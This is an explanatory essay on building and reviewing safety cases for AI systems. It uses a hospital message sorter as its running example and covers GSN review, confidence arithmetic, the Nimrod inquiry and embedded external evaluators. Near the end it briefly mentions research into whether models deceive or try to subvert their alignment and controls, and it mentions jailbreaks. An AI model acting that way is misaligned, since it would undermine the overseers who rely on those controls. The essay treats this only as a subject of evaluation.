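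The human labels have limits as well. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human annotators on medical concepts in simulated conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.93 overall but 0.77 on concepts the researchers had deliberately altered. The humans also disagreed with each other about those concepts. The paper supports using the judge for large-scale screening and reserving human review for unusual cases. However, the hospital would first need a reliable way to recognise unusual cases, and a message that both models classify as routine with high confidence would not look unusual.

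### Redesigning the system

If the hospital can't support the claim, it can leave the checker out of its risk estimate and ask whether 200 missed messages would be tolerable. For messages about urgent symptoms after surgery, they almost certainly would not be, so the hospital would have to change the system.

One possibility is a check that uses different information. Ordinary software can search pharmacy and cancer-treatment records for bleomycin under all its names, and it shares no training data with a language model. It will still miss a drug that another hospital gave and never reported, so a nurse should also ask the patient. For the message sorter, the patient could answer a few fixed questions about breathing, bleeding and pain before writing the message, and certain answers would alert a nurse however the model sorted it.

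The hospital could also make a miss less harmful. If the model only decides the order of the queue and a nurse reads every message the same day, the 200 misses become 200 delays. The hospital then has to show in the system argument that patients can safely wait that long and that nurses read the bottom of the queue properly. Nurses are more likely to do so if they can't see the model's label. Clegg and colleagues describe a similar risk, that an anaesthetist might assume a summary checked by several agents contains no critical errors.

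The hospital can keep the model out of decisions where a few hours' delay could kill a patient. Patients recovering from the riskiest operations could contact a nurse directly, and the model could sort everyone else's messages.

A carmaker has less time to catch mistakes, since reviewing a steering command after the car has moved is too late. Alexander says that using generative AI to turn spoken instructions into a car's movements could be extremely dangerous, and expects such uses to be a long way off. A safer design would let the language model choose only from a short list of requests, such as a new destination or a stop at the next safe place. Separate driving software with no language model would decide whether and how to carry out the request. A misheard instruction could then take the passenger to the wrong station, but the language model could not steer the car into oncoming traffic.

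## Reviewing the finished case and keeping it current

Once the hospital has redesigned its message sorter and finished the safety case, someone who did not write the case has to look for its faults. The GSN manual divides this review into four stages, which *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2007 paper by Tim Kelly, who developed much of the notation at York. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that it follows the rules of the notation, checks that the wording is clear enough to judge, and then challenges the reasoning. Each stage takes more skill than the one before, and the reviewer can easily run out of time before the last. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. A reviewer who has spent weeks extracting the argument from this material, which the manual calls "industrial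 archaeology", may end up commenting mainly on the presentation.

### Tracing one harm down and back up

The blanks in York's template are the quickest thing to check. The reviewer searches for leftover curly brackets, triangles, balls and choice diamonds, then lists every claim that still has a hollow diamond. Any missing module needs a recorded justification. Text can fill a blank without adding any information, as when the team defines "unacceptable outcomes" as "outcomes that the hospital does not accept".

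Next, the reviewer picks one serious harm and follows it down to the evidence. For the message sorter, the chain might look like this:

| Level | In the hospital's case | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A patient dies of a blood clot after surgery | Are some patients more exposed, such as those who write in a second language? |
| Hazard | An urgent message waits in the routine queue | What else could cause the same delay? |
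| System requirement | A nurse reads every urgent message within an hour | Why an hour? |
| Model requirement | The sorter misses no more than 2% of urgent messages | What happens to the other 2%? |
| Evidence | A test on 5,000 past messages | How many were urgent, and how many described a clot? |

The answer to the last question could show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If 100 of the 5,000 messages were urgent and the sorter missed two, the measured miss rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. If only three of those 100 messages described a clot, the test provides very little evidence about this harm.

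Working upwards from the evidence to the claims catches other mistakes. The reviewer takes a test report and asks which claim depends on it, and what the team would have done if the result had been bad. If a bad result would not have changed what the team did, the report makes the case longer without supporting it.

The upper rows deserve more time than they usually get. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They blame flawed requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. With AI, the lower rows are weak too, because nobody understands in detail how the model works.

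The reviewer can test whether the team's hazard list is complete by writing a short list of their own before reading it. Suppose the team lists 40 hazards and the reviewer lists ten, eight of which are also on the team's list. If the team found about the same share of all hazards as it did of the reviewer's, 80%, then the total is about 50 and the team has missed about ten. The true total is probably higher, because hazards that are hard to imagine are likely to be missing from both lists.

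### Assurance claim points and contrary evidence

The position of the black square that marks an assurance claim point determines what the confidence argument must establish. If the square is on the link to a context box, the team must argue that the context is right, for instance that the hazard list is complete. If it is on the line between a claim and its supporting claims, the team must explain why the supporting claims are enough. If it is on the line to a piece of evidence, the team must give reasons to trust the evidence, such as who labelled the test messages and how often the labellers disagreed.

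The reviewer should read all these arguments and be wary of any that cites people's credentials instead of justifying the step. "An experienced team compiled the hazard list" could be true even if the list had a gap in it. A better argument would describe how the team searched, what it compared the list with and which hazards it found late. The reviewer also has to look for weak steps that have no square, because York's researchers couldn't know which steps would be weak in this particular hospital.

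The reviewer then looks for evidence against the case. A rebutting doubt is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a complaint from a patient whose urgent message waited overnight. An undercutting doubt weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the possibility that the test messages all came from one clinic. GSN has an extension for adding such challenges to the diagram and marking which succeed. If the team keeps a record of the doubts it has already answered, the next reviewer doesn't have to raise them again.

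### Ten claims at 95%

A case can be unconvincing as a whole even when each of its claims looks convincing. If a top claim needs ten independent supporting claims, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% sure of the top claim, the team would need to be about 99.5% sure of each supporting claim.

Real claims are rarely independent, and the answer depends on how the doubts overlap:

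| Relationship between the ten doubts | Chance that all ten claims hold |
|---|---|
| If one claim fails, they all fail | 95% |
| Independent | 60% |
| No two claims ever fail together | 50% |

The last row is 100% minus ten doubts of 5%. This "sum of doubts" gives the lowest possible figure, so a cautious reviewer can use it without knowing how the doubts are related. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers the method relatively pessimistic and best suited to small arguments in which confidence is already high. In a case with 50 claims at 95%, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the method gives no useful answer.

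The BIG paper has no rule for combining confidence across modules. A team could have 90% confidence in each of four modules and report "high confidence" throughout, but the four 10% doubts could add up to 40%, leaving as little as 60% confidence in the four together. The hospital also can't judge how much to doubt a general-purpose module that the supplier wrote and won't show in full.

Confidence in an argument also affects the risk itself. Imagine that a team is 95% confident that a system fails at most once in a million uses, but that if the argument is wrong, the rate could be one in a thousand. The expected rate could then be as high as:

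0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051

That is 51 failures in a million uses, about 50 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of the total comes from the 5% doubt. Lowering the claimed failure rate tenfold would hardly change the result, whereas halving the doubt would almost halve it.

Bloomfield and Rushby would require more before anyone did this arithmetic. Under their method, Assurance 2.0, the supporting claims must normally entail the claim above them, meaning that claim must be true if they all are. The team must be unable to conceive of new information that would change its judgement, and it must refute every recorded doubt or accept it openly as a residual risk. The team weighs evidence by how much the evidence raises belief in a claim and whether it would also fit the opposite claim. It separates what it measured (the sorter missed 2% of last year's urgent messages) from what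 it wants to know (the sorter will miss no more than 2% next year), and needs a theory linking the two. It then combines the remaining doubts conservatively. Somebody may also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

This standard is hard to meet for a language model because, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, the theory that would connect past tests to future behaviour mostly doesn't exist. A hospital that applied the standard strictly might never finish, but trying would show where its argument relies on hope. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby also look for principled ways to make cases for less critical systems easier and cheaper, which would help a team apply York's principle of proportion.

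Some teams count doubts instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a team that has resolved eight out of ten doubts writes "8|10". This is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether the remaining two doubts are trivial or fatal.

### How a case turns into paperwork

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before, was meant to find such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, published in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

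Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. People who believe this treat the case as a document to complete. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company didn't make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed the work off without having read the reports.

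Counting the open hazards would have given a reviewer grounds to reject the case. Most of them would appear as hollow diamonds in York's notation. But nobody was examining the case closely, and a better diagram would not have changed that. In *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), Kelly had warned about the "illusion of pictures", in which an impressive diagram dazzles its readers. He also described the "apologetic" safety case, which a team writes to excuse a design that it doesn't want to pay to change.

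The absence of incidents so far does not prove that an AI system is safe, though it is just as tempting to assume so as with other systems. A message sorter that has run for six months without a complaint may be working well, or it may have failed patients who do not know that a computer put their message at the bottom of the queue.

Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but he wanted them short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to change the mindset. A BIG case with four modules and a confidence argument at each black square could easily become the kind of document he complained about.

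### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Researchers have little evidence either way. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reviewed the subject in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and found mostly opinion and very little careful evaluation. She also objected to the goal of showing that a system is safe, because people who set out to do so tend to notice evidence that it is. She would have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe.

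Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill spent a year on the question for NASA and reported in 2017. They surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and sorted the results into seven claimed benefits, with evidence and caveats for each. They found plenty of plausible reasons why a safety case might help, but few measurements. In the same year, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, also at NASA, examined methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. The inventors of these methods had usually given one example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment, and Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also produce implausible answers. That is a reason to use figures like the 60% above to find weak arguments, not to certify strong ones.

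Habli and colleagues concede that the adoption of safety cases rests on face validity, meaning the method looks to experienced people as though it should work. Better evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare. An industry that adopts safety cases also usually gets a stronger regulator at the same time, so nobody can tell which of the two improved safety. Researchers could still run smaller experiments, such as planting ten faults in a safety argument and checking whether reviewers find more of them in a GSN diagram or in ordinary prose. They could also test whether teams using all four BIG modules find hazards that teams with separate arguments miss.

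### When to reopen the case

A case is out of date as soon as something it relies on changes, so the team should name the changes that will reopen it before the system goes into use. For the message sorter, the list might begin like this:

| Change | What the hospital reopens |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model or alters a filter | Every test of the model, and the system claims that rely on those tests |
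| The hospital adds a new group of patients, such as children | The context boxes and the hazard list, then everything below them |
| A patient comes to harm, or nearly does | The claim that the incident contradicts, and others that share its evidence |
| Nurses stop reading the bottom of the queue | Claims about human checks, and the ethics module's table of risks |
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak or finds a new ability | The general-purpose module |

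The fourth change is the easiest to miss because no supplier announces it. Somebody has to go and watch the nurses work.

New versions of the model may come every few weeks. Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by the end of November. If a full review takes four weeks and a new version arrives every six weeks, the hospital's reviewers will spend two thirds of their time on the sorter. Most hospitals would skip either reviews or versions, and skipping versions is much safer if the supplier keeps the old one available.

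Dividing the case into modules reduces the work of updating it. A new model doesn't change which delays can kill a patient, so the hazard list and most of the system requirements still apply. Software can rerun the test messages overnight. Deciding whether the old tests still suit the new model takes longer, because the new model may fail in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby want tools that feed new results straight into the case, though they admit some of the existing ones are immature. Such tools could also make a case look current when nobody has thought about it for a year.

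External reviews can lag well behind the models they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November. The report it reviewed was from August and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks before the review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low. However, it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and a warning like this is most useful before the next model arrives.

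METR handled an earlier revision more efficiently. When Anthropic planned changes to its February 2026 report, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences, and promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. A hospital could ask its own reviewers to do the same, so that they reread only what has changed.

### What language models catch and miss

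Language models could make reviews much cheaper. Yu and colleagues, most of them at York University in Toronto (not the University of York), had four models review four published GSN cases, including one for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. They used the manual's four stages as criteria, tried three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times. A researcher rated the resulting 960 reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

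The models were good at spotting some structural faults. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged as unsupported the claim that the pump's designers had dealt with overinfusion (giving the patient too much of the drug). GPT-4.1 listed all the duplicate labels in the same case. But no model consistently found every duplicate or unsupported claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged two claims labelled G3 as unsupported, when only one of them was.

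The models' judgements of whether the cases were any good barely agreed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the results ran from −0.16 to 0.15. The models' reviews also criticised cases for relying on documents the models had not been given, which is of little use to a team that has the documents. Step-by-step instructions helped a lot. With these and a worked example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.95 across all the ratings, compared with 2.92 for a plain prompt.

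These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would very probably do better. The study can't show how many faults any model misses, because it had no agreed list of faults to compare the reviews with. A hospital could measure this by planting errors, such as a circular argument or a test of the wrong version, in a copy of its own case and counting how many the model finds.

For now, it is sensible to use a model to check the blanks, labels and unsupported claims, and it can suggest doubts for a person to consider. It can't detect that nurses have stopped reading the queue unless somebody supplies that information. If the same model helped write the case, its review may repeat the mistakes it made then.

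### Does anyone understand the case?

AI-written safety cases raise another worry. A good case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system, because nobody could have produced it otherwise. Barrett and colleagues point out that this no longer follows, since AI can write a coherent case that no human understands. Pressure to release systems quickly adds to the problem. Barrett and colleagues propose that a reviewer examine the decision-maker as well as the document.

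The team first writes an "understanding basis", which adds two main things to an ordinary safety case. It lists the simplifications in the argument and defends each as true enough for the decision. For the message sorter, one simplification might be that every missed message matters equally. It also compares the case with outside knowledge and explains any surprises, such as a miss rate at the hospital far below everyone else's.

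The person who will approve the system then makes a short statement claiming to understand it well enough to decide. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the way the hospital has framed that decision. For each of these, the person must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. For example, a reviewer might ask the medical director to predict how the number of missed messages would change if the sorter and its checker shared a weakness. A director who answers "20" is repeating the case's figure without understanding it. In the statement, the person also lists what they do not understand and whether it matters, and treats any unease as a possible sign of a doubt that nobody has yet put into words.

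This would have been a useful test for the people who accepted the Nimrod's safety case, and York's template includes nothing like it. Barrett and colleagues designed the tests but have not yet given them to a decision-maker, and a confident speaker might pass without understanding much. Still, an hour of questions takes little time compared with a full review, and the person being tested can't easily delegate the answers to a language model.

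### Who can review independently

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that it isn't enough for a reviewer to be a separate company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator needs expertise and independence, among other things, and must not hold equity in the company under review. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

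In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators stated their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe the gaps. Outside readers still have to take METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusions, whereas a safety case is supposed to let them trace the argument to the evidence themselves. This is especially important here because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

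OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*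 (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

Even restricted access inside a company has advantages over testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator inside the company could check the evidence for a safety argument that covers the model's whole life.

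These assessors concentrate on developers and severe risks, so they won't tell the hospital whether its message sorter is safe. The hospital needs a reviewer who knows how a surgical ward works, perhaps a clinical safety officer from another hospital, and someone who can test language models. Patients need to review the ethics module. Researchers at York could explain the template but would be poor judges of whether it was worth following.

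### Who has used the BIG argument

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* quotes McDermid as saying the approach suits shipping, cars and healthcare, but it names no organisation that had used the template.

Published applications cover only parts of the BIG argument. The Dora workshops tried the ethics pattern, and the wildfire and SMIRK cases followed AMLAS, but all three came out before the BIG paper and none joins the four modules together. No complete BIG case seems to have been published, nor any trial by a team without ties to York. Companies often keep safety cases confidential, so the approach may be used more than outsiders can see. The follow-up work by Feakins and colleagues isn't an independent response, since Habli co-wrote both papers.

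Criticism of the BIG template specifically appears to be just as scarce. Leveson and Greenblatt raise doubts about safety cases in general. Those doubts apply to BIG too, but they are not evidence that York's combination of modules is better or worse than another.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) don't mention BIG either, but in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* they want assurance to concentrate on the system and its use, with external checks on any AI component. This supports York's system module. They also call aligning opaque models an "intractable problem" and think that trying to make the model itself trustworthy typically provides little credible assurance. On that view, York should not let a developer rely on trustworthy behaviour as the only control on a dangerous capability. External checks are hardest to apply to a public chatbot, because there is little around the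 model where a check could go, and they accept that the check would probably have to be another AI.
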